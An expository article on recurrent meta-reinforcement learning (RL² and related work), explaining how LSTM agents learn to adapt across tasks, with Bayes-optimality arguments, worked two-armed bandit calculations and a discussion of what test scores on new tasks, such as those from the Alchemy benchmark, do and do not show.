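# Meta-reinforcement learning in recurrent agents: how they generalise across tasks and where they differ from human learners

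## How a recurrent network is trained to learn new tasks

Meta-reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system trains on many related tasks until it can learn another from little experience. In the recurrent version, the system is a neural network with a memory. A slow training process adjusts the network's connection weights over thousands of tasks. The weights then stay fixed, but the network still changes its behaviour as it gathers experience of a new task.

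Meta-reinforcement learning appeals to engineers because a trained agent needs little data to learn a new task. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) gives the example of an agent that must find an unmarked goal somewhere on a circle around its starting point. An ordinary algorithm that starts from scratch may need hundreds of thousands of interactions to learn one goal position, while a meta-trained agent adapts to a new one within a handful of attempts. However, meta-training takes far more data than ordinary training, and it fits the learned procedure to the training tasks, which may make that procedure less general. Psychologists are interested because people also get better at learning as they learn more things, and a trained network gives them something to compare people with. A high score on new tasks shows that the network adapts to them, but comparing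 it with people is hard because several different strategies can earn nearly the same score.

### Reinforcement learning and networks with memory

In reinforcement learning, an agent interacts with an environment. At each time step the environment is in some state, such as the position of the pieces on a board. The agent takes an action, and the environment responds with a new state and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. The return is the sum of the rewards over a stretch of time, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that a reward $k$ steps away counts $\gamma^k$ as much as an immediate one. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return. If the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, the environment is a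 Markov decision process (MDP). In meta-reinforcement learning, each task is usually one MDP.

A model-free algorithm improves the policy from rewards alone, while a model-based one also builds an explicit model of the environment (where each action leads and what reward it brings) and uses it to plan ahead.

An ordinary feedforward network computes its output from the current input and nothing else. A recurrent network also keeps a list of numbers, its hidden state, and recomputes it at every step from the new input and the previous hidden state. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network that can hold a value unchanged for many steps. It keeps a store $c_t$ and produces an output $h_t$:

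$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

Here $\tilde{c}_t$ is the candidate new content, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ are "gates", lists of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at each step. Where the forget gate $f_t$ is near 1 and the input gate $i_t$ is near 0, the stored value barely changes, so a payout from the left-hand lever on the first try can still affect a choice ninety steps later. The weights, which determine how the gates respond to inputs, are the same for every task, while the stored values depend on what has happened in the current task.

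### The procedure

Two groups published the method in November 2016. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) gave it its lasting name, which refers to treating the learning of a reinforcement learning algorithm as a reinforcement learning problem. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, called it deep meta-reinforcement learning. They took the idea from supervised learning work by Hochreiter and colleagues (2001), in which a recurrent network received each new question along with the correct answer to the previous one. Wang and colleagues replaced the correct answer with the last action and the reward it earned.

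1. Draw a task $m$ from the task distribution $\mathcal{D}$, which is the family of tasks together with their probabilities.
2. Reset the hidden state to its starting value.
3. Feed the network the current observation $x_t$, its previous action $a_{t-1}$ and the previous reward $r_{t-1}$.
4. Let the network update its hidden state and output a probability for each action, then draw an action from those probabilities and carry it out.
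5. Repeat the last two steps until the time allotted to the task runs out, keeping the hidden state throughout.
6. Adjust the weights slightly in the light of the rewards collected, and start again with a new task.
7. When training is over, freeze the weights and let the network act in tasks freshly drawn for the test, resetting the hidden state before each one.

Reward is both a training signal, which slowly changes the network's weights over many tasks, and an input, which immediately changes its hidden state and therefore its next action. To test how much the input matters, Wang and colleagues removed it and left everything else unchanged. Performance fell to chance on their bandit tasks, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between levers with unknown payoffs.

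The two founding papers differ in details that later authors mostly ignore. Wang and colleagues used an LSTM, while Duan and colleagues used a gated recurrent unit, which is similar but simpler, and added an input flag that marks the end of an attempt. The papers also use the same terms differently, which can confuse readers. Wang and colleagues call the whole period spent on one task an episode, and a single lever pull a trial. Duan and colleagues call the whole period a trial, which may contain several episodes. In their maze experiments, the agent returns to the start for each new episode, while the maze and the target stay the same. The hidden state carries over between those episodes and resets only when the task changes, so the agent doesn't have to search the same maze again each time.

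### What training maximises

Let $\theta$ stand for the weights, $\pi_\theta$ for the policy they produce, and $T$ for the number of steps the agent spends in one task. Training seeks weights that maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t\right]\right].$$

The inner average is over chance events within a task, and the outer average is over tasks. The Bayes-optimal agent for the task distribution achieves the best possible value of $J$.

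The formula has no term for exploration, but exploring can still be worthwhile because the sum covers the agent's whole time on a task, including steps on which it can use what it found out earlier. Wang and colleagues built a bandit task that illustrates this, with eleven levers, or arms, and five pulls. Nine arms give a reward of 1, and one target arm gives 5. The eleventh gives between 0.1 and 1, and the exact amount identifies the target. Pulling the eleventh arm first gives an average reward of 0.55 on that pull, against 1.4 for one of the others picked at random. But the agent can then pull the target four times, for an average total of 20.55. An agent that instead tries the other ten arms in turn until it finds the target averages 11 over the five pulls (simple arithmetic, without discounting). The trained network pulled the eleventh arm first and the target from then on.

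An agent can learn to explore even when its training objective doesn't count later reward. Rentschler and Roberts (2025) found this in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, using a transformer instead of a recurrent network. They scaled scores so that random play earns 0 and an agent that already knows the task earns 1. In a three-armed bandit, their agent scored 0.70 when a task lasted 30 episodes on average and 0.04 when the task changed after every episode. Shrinking its memory from 1,024 tokens (the units in which a transformer reads its history) to 32 lowered the score to about zero, so recurring tasks and memory were both necessary. Counting later reward mattered less. When training ignored everything after the current episode, the agent still explored in the bandit, and its score in a grid-based navigation task fell from 0.67 to 0.41. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that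 the agent's choices vary with the contents of its memory much as if it were sampling at random from its beliefs. A network trained without later reward would still have no incentive to pull Wang and colleagues' eleventh arm, so counting later reward explains some exploration but not all of it.

### The actor-critic loss

No one can compute $J$ exactly for an interesting family of tasks, so the training algorithm works from sampled episodes. Wang and colleagues used a model-free method, the advantage actor-critic. The "actor" is the network's policy output. The "critic" is a second output, $V_\theta(h_t)$, a prediction of the return still to come. In its standard form, up to constant factors, the loss that training makes as small as possible is

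$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t \Big[ -A_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t) \;+\; \beta_v \big(R_t - V_\theta(h_t)\big)^2 \;-\; \beta_e\, H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t)\big) \Big].$$

$R_t$ is the discounted reward the agent collected from step $t$ onwards, with the critic's prediction replacing rewards after the last step in the update. The advantage $A_t = R_t - V_\theta(h_t)$ measures how much $R_t$ exceeded the critic's prediction, and the first term treats it as a constant.

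Suppose the critic predicts 5 and the agent collects 7. The advantage is +2, and reducing the policy term raises the probability of the action just taken, given that hidden state. If the agent had collected 3, the advantage would be −2, and reducing the term would lower that probability. The value term trains the critic by penalising the squared error of its prediction. $H$ is the entropy of the policy, $-\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid h_t)\log \pi_\theta(a \mid h_t)$, which is largest when all actions are equally likely. The entropy term has a minus sign, so reducing the loss favours varied choices and keeps the agent from settling on one arm before it has sampled the rest.

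The coefficients $\beta_v$ and $\beta_e$ weight the second and third terms. In their bandit experiments, Wang and colleagues kept $\beta_v$ at 0.05 and lowered $\beta_e$ from 1 to 0 during training. While $\beta_e$ is above zero, the training objective differs slightly from $J$ because it also favours randomness. This bonus was zero by the end of the bandit training, so any remaining exploration came from what the network had learned.

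In their basic two-armed bandit, where each task lasts 100 pulls, they computed each update over all 100 steps. The error signal therefore passes back through all the hidden states, so a payoff on pull 90 can change how the network stores the result of pull 2. Through these updates, the weights come to encode a way of using experience. Other losses can be used, and Duan and colleagues trained their network with a different policy-optimisation method, trust region policy optimisation.

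### One episode of a two-armed bandit

*What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (Alver and Precup, 2021) uses the smallest case in the literature, a bandit with two arms. In each task, one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. Each arm is the rewarding one in half of the tasks. The agent gets ten pulls per task.

At the start of an episode, the hidden state is at its reset value and holds no information about earlier tasks. The trained network picks an arm at random. Suppose it pulls the first arm and gets nothing. The next input contains that action and the zero reward, and the LSTM uses them to compute a new hidden state. From this state, the same weights produce a probability close to 1 for the second arm. The second arm gives a reward, which is included in the next input, and the network stays with that arm for the remaining eight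 pulls, for a total of 9. A lucky first guess would have given a total of 10, and Alver and Precup's agents averaged 9.5 over many test episodes. The weights do not change during the ten pulls. The difference between the network's first and second choices comes entirely from the hidden state, which the next reset erases.

This agent had met both possible tasks in training. The basic experiment of Wang and colleagues does test a network on new tasks. They drew the payoff probability of each arm independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, trained a network with 48 LSTM units for 20,000 episodes, and then ran it for 300 more episodes with the learning rate at zero. The exact pair of probabilities in a test episode would almost never have occurred in training. Unlike in the two-task example, one pull doesn't show which arm is better, so a good player has to weigh a run of mixed results.

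### The task as a hidden state

In a standard Markov decision process (MDP), the agent observes the whole state. In meta-reinforcement learning, the agent observes its situation within the task but is never told which task it is in, and the right action depends on that. Alver and Precup therefore restate the problem as a partially observable MDP, whose full state consists of the visible observation and the hidden identity of the task. The observation may change at every step, while the task identity stays constant until the task ends. Rewards also provide information about the task identity, which is another reason to supply them as input.

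For problems of this kind the best policy depends either on the entire history of observations or on a sufficient statistic, a summary that loses nothing needed for acting well. One such summary is the belief state, here the probability of each possible task given everything observed so far (together with the current observation). Bayes' rule updates it. When the task stays fixed, the rule that Alver and Precup give reduces to

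$$b_{t+1}(m) = \eta \; b_t(m)\; P_m(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, a_t)\; P_m(r_t \mid x_t, a_t),$$

written here so as to allow random rewards. $P_m$ gives the probabilities that hold in task $m$, and $\eta$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

A bandit that Wang and colleagues used shows the rule at work. One arm pays with probability 0.75, the other with probability 0.25, and either may be the better one. An ideal learner starts at 0.5. Bayes' rule then gives these beliefs for an invented run of five pulls:

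| Pull | Arm | Reward | Probability that arm 1 is the better arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |

In the last row, a success on arm 2 is evidence against arm 1, because the two payoff probabilities always add up to 1.

In RL², the designer never codes this computation or supplies the probabilities it uses. Beck and colleagues point out that the method needs only sample tasks, from which the network may learn to model the task family implicitly. Alver and Precup hypothesise that it does, and that the LSTM works as a state estimator whose hidden state serves as the belief.

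Alver and Precup tested whether the activity of RL² carries a belief about the task by training a second agent, RL¹. Its hidden state reset after every pull, so it could not carry anything forward, but from the second pull on its input included the identity of the task. RL¹ trained at a similar pace to RL² and ended with the same behaviour and the same average of 9.5. The two agents also matched in a corridor with a goal at one end or the other. Alver and Precup take this as confirmation that the activity of RL² does carry such a belief.

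The experiment supports only the weaker claim that knowing the task's identity is enough to reproduce the behaviour. Because payoffs are certain and there are only two tasks, a single pull reveals which task the agent is in, and the agent has to remember only one bit. An agent that followed the rule "stay after a win, switch after a loss" would make the same ten pulls without representing any probabilities. Testing whether hidden states shift gradually, as in the last column of the table, would require a harder task and direct examination of the hidden states.

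### Training, adaptation and bias

"Learning" can refer to two processes in such a network. Meta-training slowly changes the weights over many tasks, here through actor-critic updates. Adaptation quickly changes behaviour within one task while the weights stay fixed. Wang and colleagues stress that the two can differ starkly, and they illustrate this with an experiment in which payoff probabilities changed slowly in some episodes and quickly in others. With the actor-critic learning rate at zero, they fitted the Rescorla-Wagner rule to the network's choices. This textbook learning rule moves an estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new outcome. The best-fitting fraction was larger in the fast-changing episodes, as it should be when old information goes out of date sooner. The fits also suggested that the network's procedure was not exactly the Rescorla-Wagner rule, so the match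 is only in behaviour. Similarly, the label "model-free" describes meta-training and leaves open how the network adapts.

A meta-test score measures adaptation through the agent's behaviour. In *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning*, Huisman, van Rijn and Plaat (2020) describe the usual division into meta-training tasks, meta-validation tasks for choosing settings such as the learning rate, and meta-test tasks for the final estimate. For an RL² agent, the score is the total reward it collects on the test tasks with its weights frozen, so poor early performance lowers the score. This total leaves out much about how the agent adapts. In *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) criticise many papers for using "performance" to mean only the total on test tasks, which leaves readers to work out the speed of adaptation from graphs.

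The strategy a network acquires depends on its inductive biases, which lead it to prefer one generalisation over another when the data fit both. Meta-training is designed to produce such biases. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) describes it as an outer loop that tunes the inductive biases of the learners in the inner loop. In Wang and colleagues' bandit tasks, for example, a network trained on pairs of arms whose payoff probabilities add up to 1 can treat a failure on one arm as evidence in favour of the other. This helps when the probabilities are linked, but these networks did worse when the arms were independent.

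Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines*, point out that the meta-learner is also a learner with its own bias, which they call a meta-inductive bias. The bias that helps with linked arms comes from the training tasks, while the meta-inductive bias comes from the architecture and training method and affects which of several workable strategies the network learns from those tasks. If designers generate tasks from a simple rule, the network may learn the rule, or it may learn statistical regularities that follow from the rule and work almost as well.

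Duan and colleagues found an early sign that the training method matters, apart from the architecture. On bandits with 50 arms and 500 pulls, their agent, trained by reinforcement learning, collected an average reward of 439, against 464 for the Gittins index, a calculation that comes close to the best possible play on such bandits. When they trained the same architecture to imitate recorded play by the Gittins method, it matched that method's performance. This showed that weights for the better strategy existed but reinforcement learning had not found them.

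### Recurrent agents in 2025 and 2026

RL² is ten years old and is now used mostly for comparison. Hoppmann and Scholz call it the earliest and simplest memory-based method and note that most newer methods use it as a baseline. They also report that recurrent agents are sensitive to initialisation, the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm and the length of history that the hidden state has to cover, and that RL² has done poorly on several harder benchmarks. Rentschler and Roberts observe that meta-reinforcement learning now more often uses transformers, which look back over the stored sequence of past steps directly instead of compressing it into a hidden state of fixed size. *Towards Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Large Decision Models* (2026) counts recurrent policies among the traditional approaches.

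Recurrent networks are still used because the computation in a transformer's standard attention, which looks back over the whole history, grows with the square of the history's length, while in newer recurrent designs it grows in proportion to the length. *METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) gives its agent the same inputs as RL² but replaces the hidden state with a small model whose parameters change by gradient steps while the agent acts. Only the agent's slow weights are frozen, since the fast weights in the small model keep changing. RL² keeps all its weights fixed while it acts and adapts only through its activity, which makes it convenient to study even where it is no longer the strongest agent.

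Claims about recurrent networks vary in how well they apply to the newer agents. Beck and colleagues note that any policy with access to the history can replace the recurrent network without changing the objective or the argument about hidden tasks. Alver and Precup extend their own account of what the memory contains to every memory-based architecture, although they tested only LSTMs. Findings about which strategy a network tends to learn apply least well, because that tendency depends partly on the architecture.

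## Theory: what the training objective rewards and what it leaves open

Meta-training raises the network's average return over sampled tasks without giving it the correct beliefs about them. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) argue in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* that the best possible solution to this training problem is the Bayes-optimal agent. This doesn't guarantee that a trained network will reach that optimum, and several quite different strategies can earn nearly the same average return.

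### From sampled tasks to Bayes' rule

The argument is easiest to follow for prediction without actions. Suppose each task is a coin whose probability of heads, $p$, is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The network does not receive $p$ as input. Before each toss it outputs a probability $q$ of heads, and the training loss is $-\log q$ if the coin lands heads and $-\log(1-q)$ if it lands tails.

Now take all the training episodes in which the first toss came up heads. The network has received the same input in every one of them, so it gives the same $q$ for the second toss. If the second toss is also heads in a fraction $m$ of these episodes, the average loss is

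$$-m\log q-(1-m)\log(1-q),$$

which is smallest at $q=m$. Coins that favour heads are over-represented in this group, because they were more likely to produce a head in the first place. With enough episodes, $m$ approaches

$$\frac{\int_0^1 p\cdot p\,dp}{\int_0^1 p\,dp}=\frac{1/3}{1/2}=\frac{2}{3}.$$

Bayes' rule gives the same answer, but the network never has to apply it explicitly, because the sampling already makes each history turn up most often in the tasks that best explain it. After $n$ heads in $t$ tosses, the best prediction is $(n+1)/(t+2)$, which Ortega and colleagues also use as an illustration. They describe training as a Monte Carlo approximation of the Bayesian objective, because it averages over a random sample of tasks instead of all of them.

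The argument extends to rewards, where the agent's own actions affect what it observes. The policy depends only on the history $h$, so after the same history it gives the same action probabilities in every task. Those probabilities therefore cancel when we compare how likely the history is under different tasks. This leaves the belief state from the previous section, written $b_h(m)$ here.

Ignoring discounting, the best expected return with $n$ steps left is

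$$V_n(h)=\max_a\sum_m b_h(m)\;\mathbb{E}_m\big[\,r+V_{n-1}(h')\mid h,a\,\big],\qquad V_0=0,$$

where $h'$ is the history after the next outcome. A Bayes-optimal agent takes a maximising action after every history it can reach. The value of exploration enters through the term $V_{n-1}(h')$.

A trained network matches the Bayes-optimal agent only if its architecture has enough capacity to express the optimal policy, training converges to that policy, and the test tasks come from the training distribution. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that no one yet knows how to measure a network's effective capacity precisely. Ortega and colleagues call convergence a "very strong assumption". On Duan and colleagues' 50-armed bandits, for instance, the network could express a better strategy than the one reinforcement learning found.

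### What a bandit player has to remember

Call the two arms in the basic task of Wang and colleagues A and B. Because their payoff probabilities are independent and uniform, an agent can play optimally if it remembers only the number of successes and failures on each arm. These counts are a sufficient statistic for the task. An arm with $s$ successes and $f$ failures has an estimated payoff probability of

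$$\frac{s+1}{s+f+2},$$

so an untried arm starts at 1/2 and rises to 2/3 after one success.

The counts leave out the order of the results, so the agent has much less to remember. Three pulls can produce 64 histories (two arms and two outcomes on each pull) but only 20 sets of counts. Before the last pull of a 100-pull episode, there are $4^{99}$ possible histories and 171,700 sets of counts.

The agent has to remember how much evidence each estimate is based on, as well as the estimates themselves. Suppose A has one success and one failure, B is untried, and two pulls remain. Both estimates are 1/2, but pulling B next gives an expected total of 13/12, while pulling A gives 21/20. B is the better choice because a single result changes its estimate more, which makes that result more useful for choosing the last pull.

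### Four pulls worked out

A much simpler player repeats its last choice after a win and switches after a loss, so it needs no counts. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) traces this rule to Herbert Robbins in 1952 and computes optimal play by backward recursion, working from the last pull to the first. The comparison below is an original calculation that applies this method to a four-pull episode.

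The arms are interchangeable at the start, so let the first pull be A. With two pulls left, there are four cases:

| Results so far | Best next pull | Expected successes in the last two pulls |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeded twice | A | 3/4 + (3/4)(4/5) + (1/4)(3/5) = 3/2 |
| A succeeded, then failed | B | 1/2 + (1/2)(2/3) + (1/2)(1/2) = 13/12 |
| A failed, B succeeded | B | 2/3 + (2/3)(3/4) + (1/3)(1/2) = 4/3 |
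| A failed, B failed | either | 1/3 + (1/3)(1/2) + (2/3)(1/3) = 13/18 |

One step earlier, three pulls remain. If A has just succeeded, staying with it gives

$$\tfrac23+\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac32+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac{13}{12}=\tfrac{73}{36},$$

while switching to B would give 67/36. If A has just failed, switching gives

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac43+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{13}{18}=\tfrac{55}{36},$$

while staying would give 49/36. The first pull succeeds half the time, so the optimal total is

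$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{73}{36}+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{55}{36}=\tfrac{41}{18}\approx 2.278.$$

All the best choices so far are also choices that the simple rule makes, or ties with them. In episodes of one, two or three pulls the rule earns exactly the optimal return: 1/2, 13/12 and 5/3. In a four-pull episode it goes wrong only on the last pull, after two particular runs of results:

- A succeeds twice and then fails. A's estimate is 3/5, but the rule switches to B, whose estimate is 1/2. This costs 1/10 of a success on average.
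- A fails, then B succeeds and fails. B's estimate is 1/2, but the rule goes back to A, whose estimate is 1/3. This costs 1/6.

Each of these runs has probability 1/12, so the average loss is $\tfrac{1}{12}\left(\tfrac{1}{10}+\tfrac16\right)=\tfrac1{45}$. The rule's expected total is therefore

$$\tfrac{41}{18}-\tfrac1{45}=\tfrac{203}{90}\approx 2.256,$$

or 99% of the optimum. As a check, averaging the rule's success rate directly over all payoff probabilities gives 1/2, 7/12, 7/12 and 53/90 for the four pulls, and these also add up to 203/90.

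Both mistakes are switches after a failure. This agrees with Donald Berry's theorem (1972), which Jacko cites, that an optimal player always stays with an arm that has just succeeded. Switching after a failure is not always optimal, because one failure may not outweigh an arm's earlier successes.

### Strategies that return barely separates

The 99% figure somewhat overstates how well the rule does, since random pulling already earns 2. The rule achieves 92% of the possible gain over random play. Even so, a gap of 1/45 is hard to detect. A four-pull return has a standard deviation of about 1.28, so each player would need roughly 26,500 test episodes before the expected gap was twice its standard error. Training uses similarly noisy returns, so there is only a weak incentive to move from the simple rule to the optimal policy.

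On some task distributions, different strategies earn the same reward. Jacko cites a 1956 proof by Bradt and colleagues that when two arms' payoff probabilities add up to 1, always pulling the arm with the higher estimated probability is optimal, whatever the prior. Both arms are equally informative, so sacrificing immediate reward gains no extra information. On Wang and colleagues' linked bandits, an agent that plans ahead can therefore earn the same as one that considers only the next pull.

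One defence of return as a measure is that longer episodes and more varied tasks would expose inferior strategies. This is true of the repeat-or-switch rule, which, as Robbins already saw, keeps returning to the worse arm at a steady rate however much evidence has built up. If the first and second arms have payoff probabilities $p$ and $q$, the rule eventually spends a fraction $(1-q)/(2-p-q)$ of its pulls on the first arm. Averaged over uniform priors, its long-run return is $(4\ln 2-1)/3\approx 0.591$ per pull, against 2/3 for a player who knows the better arm from the start. In Jacko's computations, the optimal player falls only about 5 successes short of that informed player over 3,000 pulls. The simple rule would fall about 230 short, earning 89% of the optimal player's return.

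Results from Duan and colleagues show the same pattern. They compared the Gittins index with a greedy player, which always pulls the arm with the highest estimate. These are their average rewards, with the share added:

| Arms | Pulls | Greedy | Gittins | Greedy as a share of Gittins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 100% |
| 5 | 100 | 74.8 | 78.3 | 96% |
| 5 | 500 | 380.6 | 405.8 | 94% |
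| 50 | 500 | 402.8 | 463.7 | 87% |

The Gittins index is a useful reference here, but it is not exactly optimal. Wang and colleagues describe it as Bayes-optimal for episodes of finite length, but Jacko explains that it is guaranteed to be optimal only for discounted rewards over an infinite horizon and is otherwise an approximation. Duan and colleagues' agent averaged 78.7 in the second setting, slightly above Gittins, but this doesn't mean that it beat the Bayes-optimal agent.

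However, longer episodes help less when the competing strategies are all good. With five arms and 500 pulls, UCB1, which adds a bonus to the estimates of rarely tried arms, averaged 405.8, the same as Gittins. An optimistic version of Thompson sampling, which chooses arms using random draws from its beliefs about their payoffs, averaged 406.7. But with 50 arms, Gittins averaged 463.7, ahead of UCB1 at 457.6 and optimistic Thompson sampling at 437.6.

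The tasks that separate strategies best may also be the hardest to train on. Duan and colleagues' agent did at least as well as the Gittins index in all their ten-pull settings, but with 50 arms and 500 pulls it did only about as well as optimistic Thompson sampling. A high score on a longer and more varied test is therefore more informative, but training is also less likely to have converged to the optimum.

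### Summaries that hold more or less than the belief

A sufficient statistic is minimal if it keeps only what good action requires. Ortega and colleagues point out that the training objective doesn't enforce minimality. The hidden state affects return only through the actions it leads to. A network could store "success then failure" and "failure then success" on the same arm as two different hidden states and lose no reward, as long as it chose the same action after both. It could even keep the complete history and still be Bayes-optimal.

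Although the full belief state is always sufficient, an optimal agent can also store less in some tasks. In the four-pull bandit, the last action and its result are enough to choose the second and third pulls. Before the fourth, the agent needs to know only which arm has the higher estimate. An agent can therefore score optimally whether its hidden state tracks probabilities, records the sequence of events, or holds only a few facts about what to do next.

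Researchers have to examine an agent's hidden states to tell whether it has learned compact belief states. Kuo, Dabney and Hou (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, report that agents with near-optimal policies often fail to learn them. *Bayesian Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Laplace Variational Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that estimates derived from standard recurrent agents' representations are overconfident, although its method applies a Bayesian approximation to agents that weren't trained as Bayesian agents.

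### Tasks outside the training distribution

The objective counts each history in proportion to how often it occurs in training, so a history that never occurs has no influence on the network's weights. For example, in Alver and Precup's two-armed bandit, exactly one arm always pays. If neither arm pays at test time, the network will soon have failed on both. This history is impossible in both training tasks, so Bayes' rule is undefined (it would divide zero by zero). The network will still choose an arm, but the objective does not determine which.

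A less obvious failure can occur when every individual history is possible in training but the task behind it is not. In the linked bandit with payoff probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, the Bayes-optimal agent triples its odds that arm 1 is better after a success on arm 1 or a failure on arm 2, and divides them by three after the opposite results. If it still updates this way when tested on arms that pay with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1, it keeps returning to the worse arm. Arm 1 is better but fails more often than it succeeds, so pulling it tends to lower the odds until the agent switches to arm 2. Failures on arm 2 then raise the odds until it switches back. On average, failures exceed successes by 0.2 per pull on arm 1 and by 0.8 per pull on arm 2, so the two effects balance when the agent pulls arm 1 four times as often. It therefore uses a fifth of its pulls on the worse arm, however long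 the episode lasts. The agent is optimal for its training distribution and applies Bayes' rule correctly, but its prior excludes the test task.

Alver and Precup describe training on a finite set of tasks drawn from the wider distribution. If training keeps reusing that set, the objective favours the agent that performs best on those particular tasks. With only five pairs of payoff probabilities, for example, the best agent would work out which of the five it faced, and so could perform poorly on a sixth. Drawing new tasks throughout training avoids this problem.

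Houthooft and colleagues (2018) reported that an RL² agent that had learned to move a simulated ant robot forwards could not move it backwards. Alver and Precup use the belief-state account to argue that the network could not compute the right belief because backward movement was not among the training tasks. This explanation is plausible, but the agent may simply never have learned the leg movements for walking backwards, in which case it would fail even if it had identified the task correctly.

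## Scores on new tasks and what they leave undecided

A test task can be new in several ways. It may be one more draw from the training distribution, or it may be unlike anything in training. Tests further from training can rule out more explanations of a high score:

| What is new in the test | Example | What a high score can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| A new sample from the same family | A bandit with payoff probabilities from the training range | The network stored an answer for each training task |
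| New parameter values | Goals in an area where training never put one | The procedure works only for the values used in training |
| New combinations of familiar parts | Familiar causal links in a new arrangement | The network stored a solution for each arrangement |
| A new kind of task | Walking backwards after training only on walking forwards | The procedure is tied to the training family |

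Performance on new tasks also depends on how complex the task family is. Agents have done well on unfamiliar values in a simple family and failed on new samples from a complicated one.

### New samples of the same family

Wang and colleagues scored their 2016 bandit networks by cumulative regret, the expected reward lost by pulling the worse arm. If $\mu^*$ is the payoff probability of the better arm and $\mu_{a_t}$ that of the arm pulled at step $t$, the regret over $T$ pulls is

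$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\mu^*-\mu_{a_t}\right).$$

On bandits with two independent arms and 100 pulls, the network had less regret than Thompson sampling and UCB, but more than the Gittins index. The payoff probabilities were new in each test episode, so the network can't have stored an answer for each task. Its low regret is also evidence that it wasn't using the repeat-or-switch rule from the previous section, because that rule's regret grows faster than Thompson sampling's. However, Wang and colleagues tried 100 randomly chosen training settings, picked the best five on 150 test episodes, and published the average curve for those five on another 150. The curve is therefore a fair estimate for well-chosen settings, but not for a typical training run.

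Their object-choice experiment adapted a task that the psychologist Harry Harlow gave to monkeys in 1949. A monkey chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always had food under it, while their left-right positions changed at random. After several trials, Harlow replaced the pair with a new one. With enough practice, the monkeys had to guess only on the first trial with each pair and chose correctly from then on.

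In the network's version, two photographs appeared on a simulated screen, and the agent chose one by turning its view towards it. One photograph was worth +1 and the other −1 throughout an episode of up to ten trials. Training used 1,000 photographs and the test used another 1,000. The first choice can only be a guess, worth 0 on average, so the highest possible expected score over ten trials is 9. Like the monkeys, the successful networks chose the rewarded photograph on every trial from the second onwards.

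The agent could not have succeeded through a fixed preference for one side, because the positions changed, or through stored values for particular photographs, because the test photographs were new. But it could have followed a simple rule of staying with a photograph that was rewarded and otherwise choosing the other one. An agent can tell from one outcome which photograph is better, so this rule earns the maximum reward. As in Alver and Precup's two-armed bandit, an agent can play perfectly without using probabilities.

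Wang and colleagues also report success on a harder version, in which the same photograph appears on every trial beside a different new one. The recurring photograph may be the good one or the bad one. Remembering only the chosen photograph is no longer enough, because if the agent first chooses the new photograph, it will never see that one again and has to recognise the one it passed over.

Success in the original version varied between training runs. With the best settings, 43% of runs reached the maximum with two stacked LSTMs, compared with 26% with one. Runs of the same network differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance events in training.

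### Alchemy: failure within the training family

Harlow's task has little hidden structure. In 2021, Wang, King and colleagues published *Alchemy*, a video game designed to have much more. The player dips stones into potions to make them more valuable, then drops them into a cauldron to collect points. A stone is worth −3, −1, +1 or +15. An episode has ten trials, each with three stones and twelve potions. The "chemistry", which determines what the stones are worth and what the potions do to them, stays the same throughout an episode and changes for the next one.

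The chemistries share some rules. The eight possible stone appearances form the corners of a cube, and each potion moves a stone along the cube's edges in one direction. Potions come in fixed pairs with opposite effects, so a player who learns what the red potion does also knows what the green one does. Some chemistries lack certain edges, which forces the player to take a longer route.

Wang, King and colleagues compared two trained agents with three hand-built players. The ideal observer tracks every chemistry still possible and searches for the best actions up to the end of the current trial. The oracle is told the chemistry. The random heuristic dips a stone into random potions until the stone is worth 15, then moves to another. Both trained agents played the 3D game. A variant of the transformer agent also trained and played in a symbolic version of the game, which removes vision and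 movement but keeps the same chemistry.

| Player | Mean score over 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|
| Oracle | 288.5 |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 |
| Transformer agent, 3D game | 156.2 |
| Transformer agent, symbolic version | 155.4 |
| Random heuristic | 145.7 |
| LSTM agent, 3D game | 140.2 |

The LSTM agent scored slightly less than the random heuristic. The transformer agent's score was about 8% of the way from the random heuristic's score to the ideal observer's. Its 156 points, compared with the ideal observer's 284, might look like partial mastery to a reader who didn't know the random heuristic's score.

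The test chemistries were hardly new to the agents. There are 167,424 chemistries, and each 3D agent trained for 4.44 million episodes, so it saw each one about 27 times on average. In the symbolic version, agents trained for a billion episodes and saw each chemistry about 6,000 times on average. The agents therefore failed even on tasks that barely differed from those in training.

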